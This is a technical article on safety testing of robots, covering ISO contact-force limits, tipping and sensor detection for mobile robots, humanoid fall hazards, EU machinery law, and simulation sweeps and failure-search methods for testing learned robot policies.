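When an arm works too close to people to be kept at a safe distance, the installer has to show that contact will not hurt anyone, even with the arm at its most dangerous. The biomechanical limits for contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, most of which ISO moved into Part 2 in 2025. The new edition gives the limits in Annex M and guidance on validation in Annex N. Both annexes are informative, meaning they are advisory and not binding, but the main text includes biomechanical limits among the things to verify.

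Each body region has a pressure limit and a force limit. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on a tool or workpiece, and force limits for broad surfaces such as the robot's arm. The 2016 specification allowed 65 N on the face, 140 N on the hand or chest and 220 N on the thigh if the robot clamps that part of the body against something. It allowed twice as much for a brief blow to a part that can move away, except on the head. The single limit of 200 N that Fan and colleagues applied in their simulations would be too high for a clamped hand.

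The pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person first felt pain. The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the results, so about three-quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below that pressure. The limits therefore mark discomfort more than injury, and they are based only on data from adults.

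To measure a contact, the tester puts an instrument where the body part would be and lets the robot hit it. The instrument has a force sensor behind a spring about as stiff as that body part (75 N/mm for a hand, 25 N/mm for a chest), with a pressure-sensitive film on top. In a sample protocol for such measurements, Fraunhofer (2022) notes that the result depends on both the robot's force and speed monitoring and passive protection such as padding.

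A simple model from the 2016 specification shows which conditions to look for. The peak force is

F = v × √(μ × k)

where k is the stiffness of the body part and μ combines the two colliding masses: 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body. The robot's mass in this model is half the arm's moving mass plus the payload, and ISO counts the gripper as part of the payload. Suppose the example arm has 20 kg of moving parts, a 1 kg gripper and a 2 kg tub, which gives 13 kg. A hand weighs about 0.6 kg.

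| Situation | μ | Force at 1 m/s | Limit | Highest speed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand free to move away | 0.57 kg | 207 N | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand trapped against the table | 13 kg | 987 N | 140 N | 0.14 m/s |

Trapping the hand lowers the permissible speed by a factor of almost ten. The load matters much less. Without the tub, the force falls by 8% on the trapped hand and by less than 1% on the free hand. A tester should therefore spend most of the effort looking for places where the arm can pin a hand against the table, the tray or its own links. Raising the table by 5 cm can turn a harmless gap under the gripper into a trap.

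The model assumes that the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact, which can make its force estimate too low. At 75 N/mm, an arm that pushes only 2 mm into a trapped hand before it reacts will exceed 140 N, even if it is moving very slowly. A measurement on the real arm therefore has to follow the calculation.

### Mobile robots

Wheeled robots can also tip over. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482, for service robots, both address stability. In a demanding test, the robot brakes as hard as it can on the steepest permitted slope while carrying the heaviest load in its highest position.

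Take a 60 kg base with its centre of mass 25 cm above the floor, which lifts a 40 kg load to a height of 1.2 m. The combined centre of mass is then 63 cm up. Suppose it is also 25 cm behind the front wheels. The robot tips forward when

(a + g × sin θ) × h > g × cos θ × b

where a is the braking deceleration, θ the downward slope, h the height of the centre of mass and b its distance behind the front wheels. On a level floor, the robot can brake at up to 3.9 m/s² before it tips. On a 5° ramp, the limit is 3.0 m/s². An emergency brake set to 3.5 m/s² will pass the test on a level floor and throw the robot over on the ramp. With the load lowered to 50 cm, the same stop on the ramp would be safe, since the limit rises to about 6 m/s².

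Stronger brakes shorten a robot's stopping distance, which makes it less likely to hit somebody, but they also make it more likely to tip over. If a team tests stopping distance only with a low load and stability only at a standstill, the robot can pass both tests and still fall over when it brakes.

Mobile robots also have to detect people, and ISO 3691-4 uses two cylinders as stand-ins. One is 70 mm across and 400 mm tall, roughly the size of a lower leg, and the other is 200 mm across and 600 mm long and lies on the floor. Their surface matters as much as their size, because a laser scanner measures the light that returns to it, and a dark object returns little. Makers of safety scanners commonly state the protective range for a surface that reflects 1.8% of the light. White paper reflects about 90%, or 50 times as much. Since the signal falls with the square of the distance, the scanner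 could detect the paper about seven times as far away. Anyone who tests with a white carton will therefore greatly overestimate the distance at which the robot can detect black trousers.

The worst lighting depends on the type of sensor. Unlike an ordinary camera, a laser scanner emits its own light, so it works in complete darkness, but direct sunlight can overwhelm its signal. DGUV accordingly refers to different parts of the IEC 61496 standard for laser scanners and stereo cameras.

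ASTM, an American standards body, publishes test methods for mobile robots through its committee F45. In a separate practice, F3218, it asks testers to record the lighting along with conditions such as temperature, humidity and the floor surface. This lets two laboratories compare their results, but a vehicle that passes in a well-lit hall may never be tested in a dim one, because that test is optional.

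Standards for mobile robots still lag behind the machines. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery. Positioning of safeguards* (2024), the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added a calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction. In a guide to validating service robots, Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for production engineering, notes that a mobile arm in a home must largely do without fixed safety equipment. It has to monitor its surroundings with its own sensors, which is hard to do reliably when those surroundings change.

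### When cutting the power is dangerous

All the tests so far are based on the assumption that a stopped robot is safe. This is reasonable for an arm on a pedestal, because its brakes hold it in place. But a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power may bring it down on the person who pressed the button. Locking the joints doesn't help much, because a rigid robot also topples.

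Humanoids now weigh up to nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a July 2026 report in Mint. If a robot 1.7 m tall falls like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s (√(3 × g × L), where L is the robot's height), and it can land anywhere within 1.7 m of its feet. By comparison, the model arm above could touch a trapped hand at no more than 0.14 m/s.

No published ISO standard covers this danger in factories. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), will cover machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

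*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company with a seat in the working group, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, consistent with the mid-2028 publication date in Mint's report. In October 2025, Fraunhofer IPA (2025) still listed the standard as a working draft. ISO has since opened consultation on a committee draft, the next stage, with further drafts and votes to come. The draft does not cover robots in homes or robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control. A second part, on installing these robots safely in a workplace, will follow.

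David Reger, the founder of Neura Robotics, told Mint that his company's 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. Testing that claim would mean disabling a knee mid-stride while the robot carries a load in its hands on a slope, then measuring how far from its feet any part of it lands.

Dexmate builds long-armed robots on wheeled bases and puts the battery and electronics in the base to keep the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall", but that depends on the load, because the arms reach up to warehouse racks and a heavy box at that height raises the centre of mass, as in the tipping example. Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, which is the oldest solution and the easiest to check.

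### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets no test loads or speeds. Manufacturers must assess the risks, design the machine to reduce them, and keep a technical file with the results of the calculations and tests that demonstrate this. Most will rely on standards such as ISO 10218 for the details. CEN (2025), the European standards committee, published a European edition of ISO 10218 with an annex that matches it to the requirements of the outgoing directive.

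The regulation adds requirements for machines that learn. If a machine's behaviour is meant to evolve after sale, the risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise later. An independent body must also assess any system that uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. It is unclear whether this includes a neural network that no longer changes after training. A policy that only moves tubs, while a separate device limits the robot's speed, would probably not need the independent assessment because it performs no safety function.

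### What protective functions leave to the policy

Another laboratory can repeat a prescribed bench test with the same load and the same spring, and the test measures the force on a hand or the stopping distance, both of which bear directly on harm. Few of the experiments on learned policies have either strength. But bench tests don't assess how the robot decides what to do, so the example arm would get the same stopping distance and contact force with a well-trained policy as with a very poor one.

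Safety engineers reply that this is intentional. A speed limiter or a scanner that stops the arm works independently of the policy, however badly the policy performs. These functions also have to be far more reliable than any learned policy has been shown to be. One way to meet the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, according to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview by KEBA, a maker of robot controls. That is less than one dangerous failure in about 260 years of continuous work, so watching a policy pick up tubs could not demonstrate such a rate.

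The reply is convincing in the case where the robot arm hits the worker's forearm on its way to the tray. If the force limits are right for that contact, the worker will feel only a bump, whatever motion the policy commanded.

It is much weaker for a dropped load. A damp 2 kg tub that slips from a height of 1 m lands on a foot at 4.4 m/s, even if the arm never exceeded its speed or force limit. IBF Solutions says a normal stop under the new edition should not release the load unintentionally, but this doesn't help if the policy gripped the load poorly.

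The policy can also change the hazard that the installer measured. A contact test with a smooth plastic tub shows that the pressure on a hand stays within the limit. If the policy misidentifies a pair of scissors as a tub handle and the arm carries them across the table, the arm's force may be the same, but the pressure at the tip will be many times higher. Conventional robots rarely raise this problem because they pick up what the programmer specified, whereas a robot with a learned policy that accepts written instructions may pick up anything within reach.

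For a humanoid, the reply fails because stopping is not always safe. The protective function has to choose between stopping, stepping aside and sitting down, and the right choice depends on where people are and what the robot is carrying. The safety system then has to make some of the judgements that engineers wanted to keep out of it. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that, according to Mint, interprets sensor data about possible hazards to decide whether the robot should stop or can keep working. If a neural network interprets the data, it can misread a scene just as the policy can, and detecting a black cylinder in a test hall is weak evidence that it will recognise a person in a dark coat crouching behind a trolley.

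## Simulation tests that change one condition at a time

Bench tests don't show how the policy behaves when the tub gets heavier or the room gets darker, so engineers often test this first in a simulator. The simplest test is a fixed sweep. The tester changes one factor through a list of preset values, keeps the others at their nominal values, and records the success rate at each setting. The tester then returns that factor to its nominal value and repeats the process with the next one.

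Sweeping each of the example arm's four factors through five values takes 17 settings, because all four sweeps share the nominal setting. A full grid would have 625 settings. At 100 runs per setting, the sweeps need 1,700 simulated picks.

### Reading the curve

A degradation curve plots success rate against the factor being varied. Berndt, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured one for mass in *PiHand*. They used three methods to train simulated hands to pick up an object and carry it along a set path. Their own method, PiHand, starts from recordings of people handling objects. One comparison method starts from hand movements alone, and the other learns from scratch by trial and error.

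| Object mass | PiHand | Hand movements only | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × nominal | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.7% |
| Nominal | 72.4% | 62.8% | 58.5% |
| 2 × nominal | 71.4% | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| 4 × nominal | 64.0% | 20.6% | 27.6% |

At four times the nominal mass, PiHand lost 11.7% of its success rate (about 8 percentage points), and the other two lost 67.2% (about 42 points) and 52.8% (about 31 points). Papers report both relative losses and percentage points, and the difference matters most for weak policies. A policy that falls from 20% to 10% has lost only 10 points, but half its successes. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer set of robustness tests, measures each policy against its own score in unchanged conditions, using the same test software. That makes policies easier to compare, but a reader still needs the starting score, because a policy that succeeds 5% of the time in every condition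 would look perfectly robust.

The failure boundary again depends on the failure rate used to define it. For a 50% failure rate, a straight line between the measured points puts the boundary at about 1.6 times the nominal mass for the hand-movement method and 1.8 times for the method that learned from scratch. PiHand never reaches that rate in the tested range. It crosses a 30% failure rate between two and four times the nominal mass, while the others already exceed 30% at the nominal mass.

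PiHand's curve is almost flat up to twice the nominal mass, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that weight doesn't matter. Four points also can't show whether success declines gradually after that or drops sharply at, for example, three times nominal. Four times nominal is a reasonable load to test on the example arm, because its maker promises 2 kg and the nominal tub weighs 500 g.

The ranking also changed when the mass doubled. At nominal mass, the hand-movement method did better than the one that learned from scratch, but at double the mass it did worse.

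Each curve comes from a single training run. The success rate of the method that learned from scratch had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs at nominal mass, so small gaps between methods could be due to chance. The gaps at four times the mass are much larger.

The results also depend on the pass mark. A run failed if the object strayed more than 10 cm from its path. When Berndt and colleagues reduced the tolerance to 5 cm at nominal mass, the method that learned from scratch lost 22 points, about twice what it lost when the mass doubled.

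### What separate sweeps miss

A sweep shows the effect of one factor only when all the others are at their nominal values. According to the grip formula, the example arm can hold a 500 g tub at any friction coefficient above about 0.07. It would therefore pass a friction sweep from 0.4 down to 0.2 with 500 g tubs, and the tester would conclude that damp tubs are no problem. The arm would also pass a mass sweep with dry tubs, but neither sweep includes the damp 2 kg tubs that it mostly drops.

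When Berndt and colleagues halved the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.35, the three methods lost only 5% to 8% of their success. In the grip formula, halving the friction reduces the margin as much as doubling the mass does, yet the hand-movement method lost 36% when the mass was doubled. Slipping is therefore probably not the main problem with heavy objects in these tests. The weight may instead drag the hand off its path, which also counts as a failure. The friction results need the same caution, because all the friction runs used the nominal mass and so don't show what happens when an object is both slippery and four times as heavy.

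To find such interactions, a tester has to change two factors together and compare the result with the separate losses. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, define a measure for this. It uses four success rates: with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. Their definition simplifies to

Δ = (s_both × s_neither − s_first × s_second) / (s_neither + s_first + s_second + s_both)²

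The measure Δ is zero when the separate losses multiply, and negative when the combination is worse than that. Suppose the arm delivers 100% of dry 500 g tubs, 95% of dry 1.8 kg tubs and 99% of damp 500 g tubs. If the losses multiplied, it would deliver 94% of damp 1.8 kg tubs. In the earlier example it drops nearly all of them. If it delivers 2%, Δ is about −0.1.

### The Colosseum

Most later work of this kind resembles *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which changed 20 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer and emptying a dishwasher, in 14 ways. The changes covered the color, texture and size of objects, the table and background, the light, the camera position, clutter, friction and mass. The team tested five policies of the time, four of which had been trained on 100 demonstrations per task with none of these changes.

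Changing one condition at a time typically lowered the policies' success rates by 30% to 50%. Making all the changes in one scene lowered them by at least 75%. One policy, PerAct, fell from about 34.5% to 6.4%. Training it on scenes with all the changes recovered about 21 of the 28 percentage points it had lost.

Pumacay and colleagues see some compounding in the combined result, but a 75% drop in successes doesn't by itself show that the factors interact. If 14 factors each independently removed 10% of the remaining successes, only 23% would be left. Someone would have to test the factors in pairs to find out which combinations do extra damage.

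The team also checked whether the same changes reduced performance on a physical arm. They 3D-printed the objects for four of the tasks, then trained one PerAct policy in simulation and another on five real demonstrations per task. The two policies' success rates were moderately correlated, with an average R² of 0.614, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For seven factors, including light color, table color and clutter, R² was between 0.74 and 0.94. For object color, table texture and camera position, it was only about 0.5.

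The two policies were trained separately, so the comparison is about which kinds of change cause trouble and doesn't show that a simulator can predict a particular robot's failures. On the real arm, a new object color cut success by 82.6%, while a new object size slightly improved it. The team tried only two variants of each factor.

### Why results on lighting disagree

Changes in lighting were among the most damaging in The Colosseum, but some later studies found that they hardly matter. The results differ partly because of the robots' cameras. Fei and colleagues took LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which most VLA developers report results, and changed it in seven ways. The table shows success rates for some of the ten policies they tested. OpenVLA-OFT appears twice, once with a camera on the robot's wrist and once with only an outside camera.

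| Policy | Unchanged | Light | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 4.0% | 41.1% | 63.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3% | 68.2% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% |

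Across all ten policies, the lighting changes lowered success rates by between 6 and 72 points. OpenVLA-OFT's rate fell by 11 points with the wrist camera and 27 without it. When Fei and colleagues then blacked out the outside view, policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. The image from a camera a few centimetres from the object looks much the same in most lighting. Apparent robustness to light can therefore depend on one camera, and an arm with a smeared wrist lens may lose that robustness.

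Results also depend on the policy. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained on recordings of real robot arms. The two simple simulated tasks were to put a banana in a bowl and to put both a banana and a cube in a bowl. They report 90% to 100% success under changes in color, shadow and brightness, with brightness varying by a factor of 500. Their detailed results support those figures only for π0.5, the newest of three VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence.

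| Light | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted color | 97% | 93% | 7% |
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposed | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All three were fine-tuned on the same recordings, so that stage of training cannot explain the differences. The samples are small. Yang and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points for ten runs of a task when success is near 50%, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 100% and 0%.

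The π0 column also shows why "lighting" is too broad a factor. π0 would have scored about as high as π0-FAST in a test that only dimmed the lamps. Each lighting change in The Colosseum used random red, green and blue values between black and mid-grey. Some changes tinted the scene, some left it nearly dark and many did both, so the results can't separate the effect of color from that of brightness. The policies tested there had also trained mostly on scenes with a single kind of light, whereas π0.5's training included real rooms.

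All these simulations may understate the effect of a dim room, because a real camera's images also become noisier or blurrier in low light. Fei and colleagues test noise and blur as a separate change, which lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 20 points on its own. Trials of real arms under colored lamps avoid this problem because the images include the camera's actual noise.

### Where the object lies

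In the original LIBERO tests, objects start almost exactly where they were during training. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved them. The models OpenVLA and π0, which had succeeded more than 90% of the time, failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. π0.5 kept working up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with moved objects, it succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two models scored zero.

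Videos of the runs suggest that this happened because the policies reached for the place where the object had been in training. When Zhou and colleagues removed the object, the gripper closed on empty space, and when they put a different object there, the policy picked that up instead. They conclude that the policies had largely memorised movements. The tests included no people, but an arm that doesn't check whether the object is there may also close its gripper on a person's hand.

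Yang and colleagues found a milder effect with policies trained on real recordings. They placed objects at random within 10, 20 or 30 cm of the nominal position. π0.5 succeeded in 95%, 95% and 62.5% of runs, and π0-FAST in 55%, 40% and 35%. The policies were most likely to succeed with objects about half a metre from the robot's base, probably because the arm reaches that distance most easily. One likely reason the effect was milder is that the real recordings contain objects in many positions, while the LIBERO demonstrations repeat nearly the same few positions.

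Policies have since improved on several of these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 87.8% across the LIBERO-Plus changes, 2.1 points above π0.5. When the arm started in a different pose, the new policy succeeded in 96.2% of runs, compared with 6.6% for π0. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult. The low scores from 2025 therefore apply to the particular policies tested, and a team would need to repeat the sweep to learn how its own policy performs.

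### How the range decides the ranking

Most of these papers rank factors by how much they harm performance. *HLO-AMP* (Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to carry boxes in both arms, then tested it in simulation with three factors beyond their training ranges. Tripling the range of box masses, to an average of 10.3 kg, halved the success rate. Changing the box dimensions by 15% reduced the success rate to between 87% and 99% of its nominal value, and changing them by 30% reduced it to between 65% and 75%. Pushing the box three times as hard reduced it only to 98%.

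Sleiman and colleagues conclude that the policy is more sensitive to dimensions than to mass, although the largest loss came from changing the mass. Their conclusion is reasonable per unit of change, since the dimensions changed by only 30% and the mass by a factor of three. Ranking the tests by loss alone would put mass first, but that ranking depends on how far the testers changed each property.

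The real G1 completed two of three attempts with a 7 kg box and none of three with an 8 kg box. Many boxes in the tripled mass range would have been too heavy for its motors under any policy, so part of the loss in that test reflects the robot's hardware.

Narrow ranges can mislead in the opposite direction. The Colosseum drew its friction coefficients from 0.75 to 1.0, which excludes surfaces as slippery as the damp tub, whose coefficient is about 0.2. It varied object size by 25% either way in a basketball task but by only 5% in a hockey task, so its finding that size matters relatively little applies to small changes. If Yang and colleagues had stopped testing at 20 cm, π0.5 would have seemed unaffected by position.

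A fairer comparison would test each factor at its own declared limit and somewhat beyond. For the example arm, that means multiplying the nominal mass by four but raising the table by only 5 cm. Ranking the factors by these results would show customers which declared limit the arm is most likely to fall short of. The arm can still perform badly at values between the preset ones, so some teams use search programs such as Eva-VLA to look for the worst case.

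### Counting drops as well as successes

The main criticism of these sweeps is that almost all of them measure success, which is a poor indicator of danger. Sleiman and colleagues are a partial exception because they also counted the runs in which the robot lost its two-armed hold on the box at least once. They compared their policy with three alternatives, allowing each 20 seconds to finish the task.

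| Method | Success | Runs with a dropped box |
|---|---|---|
| HLO-AMP, trained with the box present | 80.7% | 26.8% |
| Trained with random forces on the hands in place of a box | 77.1% | 78.0% |
| Trained without a box or substitute forces | 50.3% | 42.9% |
| One network for the whole task | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The first two methods differ by less than 4 points in success, but the second dropped the box in nearly three times as many runs. Both usually got the box to its destination because they could pick it up again after a drop. The success rates therefore barely reflect a difference that a person standing beside the robot would notice. The last method never dropped the box because it never learned to lift it. In its few successes, it kicked the box along the floor to the target.

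In some of the sweeps, the drop rate also shows effects that the success rate does not. When Sleiman and colleagues gave their policy 40 seconds, success rose to 87.9%, but the share of runs with a drop also rose slightly, to 28.4%. Doubling the range of starting positions and goals then reduced success by 6 points and raised the drop rate to 33.2%. With pushes three times as hard, the drop rate rose from 26.8% to 29.1%, while success barely changed.

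This is still a crude measure of harm. It counts every lost hold the same, whether the box weighs 1 kg or 8 kg and whether it slips a few centimetres or falls from chest height. It also does not cover collisions between the robot and a person.

The simulators could supply much more data on the robots' errors. RoboLab automatically records dropped objects, gripper collisions and grasps of the wrong object. It counts one run as a success even though the arm dropped a milk jug outside the bin along the way. But Yang and colleagues report only success rates and completion times for the lighting and position tests.

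Simulators also calculate contact forces, which Sleiman and colleagues used in training to penalize their policy for contacts above 6,000 N. That threshold is more than 40 times the 140 N limit for a trapped hand in the 2016 specification. It can discourage violent impacts, but a robot could stay below it and still crush someone's fingers.

A sweep of the example arm could therefore produce several curves from the same runs: the share of tubs delivered, the share dropped from above the table, and the share of runs with a contact above 140 N. The hazard tests by Lyu and colleagues give some reason to expect these curves to diverge. If the drop curve for damp tubs starts to climb at 1 kg while the arm still delivers most of them, the maker would have to set the limit for damp loads based on the drop curve.

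## Computer searches for conditions that make the robot fail

A fixed sweep runs as many tests at masses the arm always lifts as at masses it sometimes drops. A *failure search* uses the results so far to choose the next conditions. With a single factor, a person could do this by hand. If the example arm holds a damp tub at 1 kg and drops it at 2 kg, the next test should be at 1.5 kg, and the one after that at 1.25 or 1.75 kg, depending on the result. With ten or twenty factors and results that vary by chance, an algorithm has to choose the conditions.

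Most of these algorithms run the robot in a simulator under various conditions, score each run, use the scores to choose the next conditions, and repeat. They differ mainly in what the score measures, which determines the kind of failure they find.

### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing began with aircraft. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, software that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots how to avoid other planes. They wanted to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

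Likelihood matters because some failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car can swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid, but a designer learns little from such a crash. Lee and colleagues therefore search for the most likely failure.

The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step t the surroundings do something random, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's movement. If x_t is this disturbance and s_t the current situation, the search looks for the sequence that maximises

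p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × p(x_2 | s_2) × …

provided that the run ends in a failure. A program chooses the disturbances by reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward:

- At each step before the end, the reward is log p(x_t | s_t), so unlikely disturbances cost more.
- If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a large fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, the program loses points in proportion to the miss distance, such as how far apart the planes were.

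Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The miss distance helps at the start, when every run is safe, because it distinguishes near misses from wide ones.

Suppose a worker's hand is 4 cm from the path of the example arm and moves at random over four steps, with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. The hand could reach the path in one jump of 4 cm or a slow drift of 1 cm per step. For a normal distribution, a movement of z standard deviations lowers the log-probability by z²/2 compared with no movement. The jump therefore lowers it by 8 and the drift by a total of 2. This makes the drift about 400 times as likely (e⁶), so the search would report the drift.

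The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the team could neither read nor set. They could control only the random seeds, the numbers from which a simulator generates its chance events. The same seeds in the same order reproduce the same run, so a list of seeds can stand for a situation. The search builds a tree of these lists:

1. It starts at the beginning of the run and follows seeds it has tried before, each time choosing the one with the highest value of Q + c × √(log N / n). Q is the average reward that followed the seed, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has reached this point, and c sets how much to favour rarely tried seeds. Occasionally it adds a new seed.
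2. When it reaches a list that is not yet in the tree, it adds the list.
3. It finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It adds up the reward and updates Q for every seed along the way.

After many repetitions, it returns the best list, which engineers can replay to watch the failure. Lee and colleagues also run two versions of a system side by side to find failures that occur only in the new one. For the example arm, this could show what a retrained policy has become worse at.

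Koren and colleagues describe a version for driving. A car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s from 35 m away, and the program controls both the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Replacing the pedestrian with a worker's hand would give a reasonable test of the arm, but the test would need a model of how workers move their hands. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene, and that it can find one failure but miss a more likely one.

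Lee and colleagues also argue that the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the likelihood of all others. This holds for each individual sequence of events, but a thousand less likely sequences can together be far more probable. They also do not distinguish between degrees of failure. If the force limit for a trapped hand is 140 N, a contact of 141 N counts the same as one of 900 N, and the program will report the 141 N contact if it is slightly more likely.

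### The largest violation

*Falsification* takes the opposite approach and looks for the run that breaks a written rule by the widest margin. The tester turns the rule into a robustness score, which is positive when a run obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. For the trapped hand:

robustness = 140 N − highest contact force in the run

A peak of 95 N scores +45, and a peak of 170 N scores −30.

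A general-purpose optimiser then varies the conditions to lower the score. One such method, simulated annealing, makes small random changes and keeps those that lower the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that raise the score, but fewer of them as the search continues.

Even when no run has failed yet, a robustness score shows which one came closest to the limit. A record of successes and failures doesn't include that information. The spare friction in the grip formula could serve as the score when the failure is a dropped tub.

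Combining several rules is harder because the usual approach is to take the lowest of the individual scores, and newtons and centimetres are not comparable. Dividing each score by its limit makes a force of 170 N, which is 21% over its limit, count about the same as passing 4 cm from a person when the rule requires 5 cm. Before the search starts, the tester has to judge whether the two are equally dangerous.

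Lee and colleagues point out that falsification ignores how likely the conditions are, so it might return an unlikely failure, such as one where a hand darts under the gripper at just the wrong moment. It also generally cannot prove that no failure exists. Formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively, can prove this for the model, but it scales poorly to large systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model or check only part of it.

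### The worst case for a learned policy

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched for the conditions in which VLAs do worst on the LIBERO tabletop tasks. It tested three kinds of change, one at a time: turning an object to any angle (set by three numbers), shining a spot of light on the scene (four numbers, for its position, width and brightness), and moving a printed picture, such as a barcode, around the tabletop (two numbers).

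Their score measures how much the policy's movements differ from those in the unchanged scene, and adds a large bonus if the task fails. The difference in movement guides the search before it has found any failures. A difference alone doesn't count as a failure, because there is often more than one good way to reach for a cup.

The search uses an algorithm called CMA-ES, which works as follows:

1. Start with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the settings.
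2. Draw ten settings from it and run the policy under each.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the settings that scored highest, and stretch or shrink it to match their spread.
4. Repeat for up to 50 rounds.

CMA-ES needs only the results of the runs, so a tester can use it on a policy whose internal workings are secret. The table gives average failure rates over four groups of tasks. UniVLA is a VLA trained partly on internet videos.

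| Policy | Unchanged | Object, random | Object, search | Light, random | Light, search | Picture, random | Picture, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0% | 83.0% | 38.0% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% | 26.0% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88.0% | 12.5% | 34.5% | 14.3% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% |

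The random columns show how much the search adds. For every policy except π0.5, turning objects at random produces more than half of the increase in failures that the search produces. The search matters most for the printed picture, which raised UniVLA's failure rate by 7 points at random positions and by more than 56 points at the positions the search found. A tester who tried only a few random positions would probably have concluded that the picture was harmless.

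Even the worst lighting in the search had little effect on π0.5, which fits the results of the lighting sweeps. But Liu and colleagues had excluded extreme over- and underexposure, so the search could not include a nearly dark room.

The worst cases also occupy only a small part of the range. In one group of tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time when objects were at the angles the search had found. When Liu and colleagues made the search's final distribution of angles ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random angles. A customer might rarely encounter such an angle by chance, but a conveyor that delivers every tub at the same angle could produce it on every pick.

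Some of these cases may also be impossible for any policy. Liu and colleagues allow any angle because a cup can get knocked over, but some orientations may leave the gripper with nothing it can hold. A team learns little about the policy from such a failure, so before acting on a worst case, it should check that another controller, or a person guiding the arm, can complete the task.

After Liu and colleagues retrained π0.5 on scenes that the search had found, its worst-case failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for turned objects and from 45.5% to 24.3% for the picture. Its failure rate in unchanged scenes rose from 4% to 5%. They also showed failures from all three kinds of change on a physical arm and noticed jerky, oscillating movements. Such movements could hurt somebody nearby, but the failure rates in the table count only unfinished tasks.

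### Predicting failures without running the robot

Eva-VLA has to run the policy for every setting it tries. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, instead collect a limited number of runs and train a second program to explore the conditions between and around them:

1. People choose some variations, such as object colours and light levels. The team runs the policy under each and labels the run a success or a failure.
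2. A neural network converts the image and a short description of each run into 512 numbers. Training places runs with the same outcome close together and runs with different outcomes far apart.
3. A reinforcement-learning program jumps from point to point among these numbers. After each jump, it looks up the nearest recorded run. It gains points if that run failed and loses some if it succeeded. The reward for a failure shrinks with distance from the recorded runs, and repetition costs points.
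4. After training, the program ranks variations by how likely they are to cause failure, including some that nobody has run.

If the team already has a list of possible changes, a simpler version adds them one at a time until the policy fails. For example, it might make the table black, then cut the light to 50%, then change the table's size. Unlike a sweep of single factors, this can reveal failures caused by a combination of changes.

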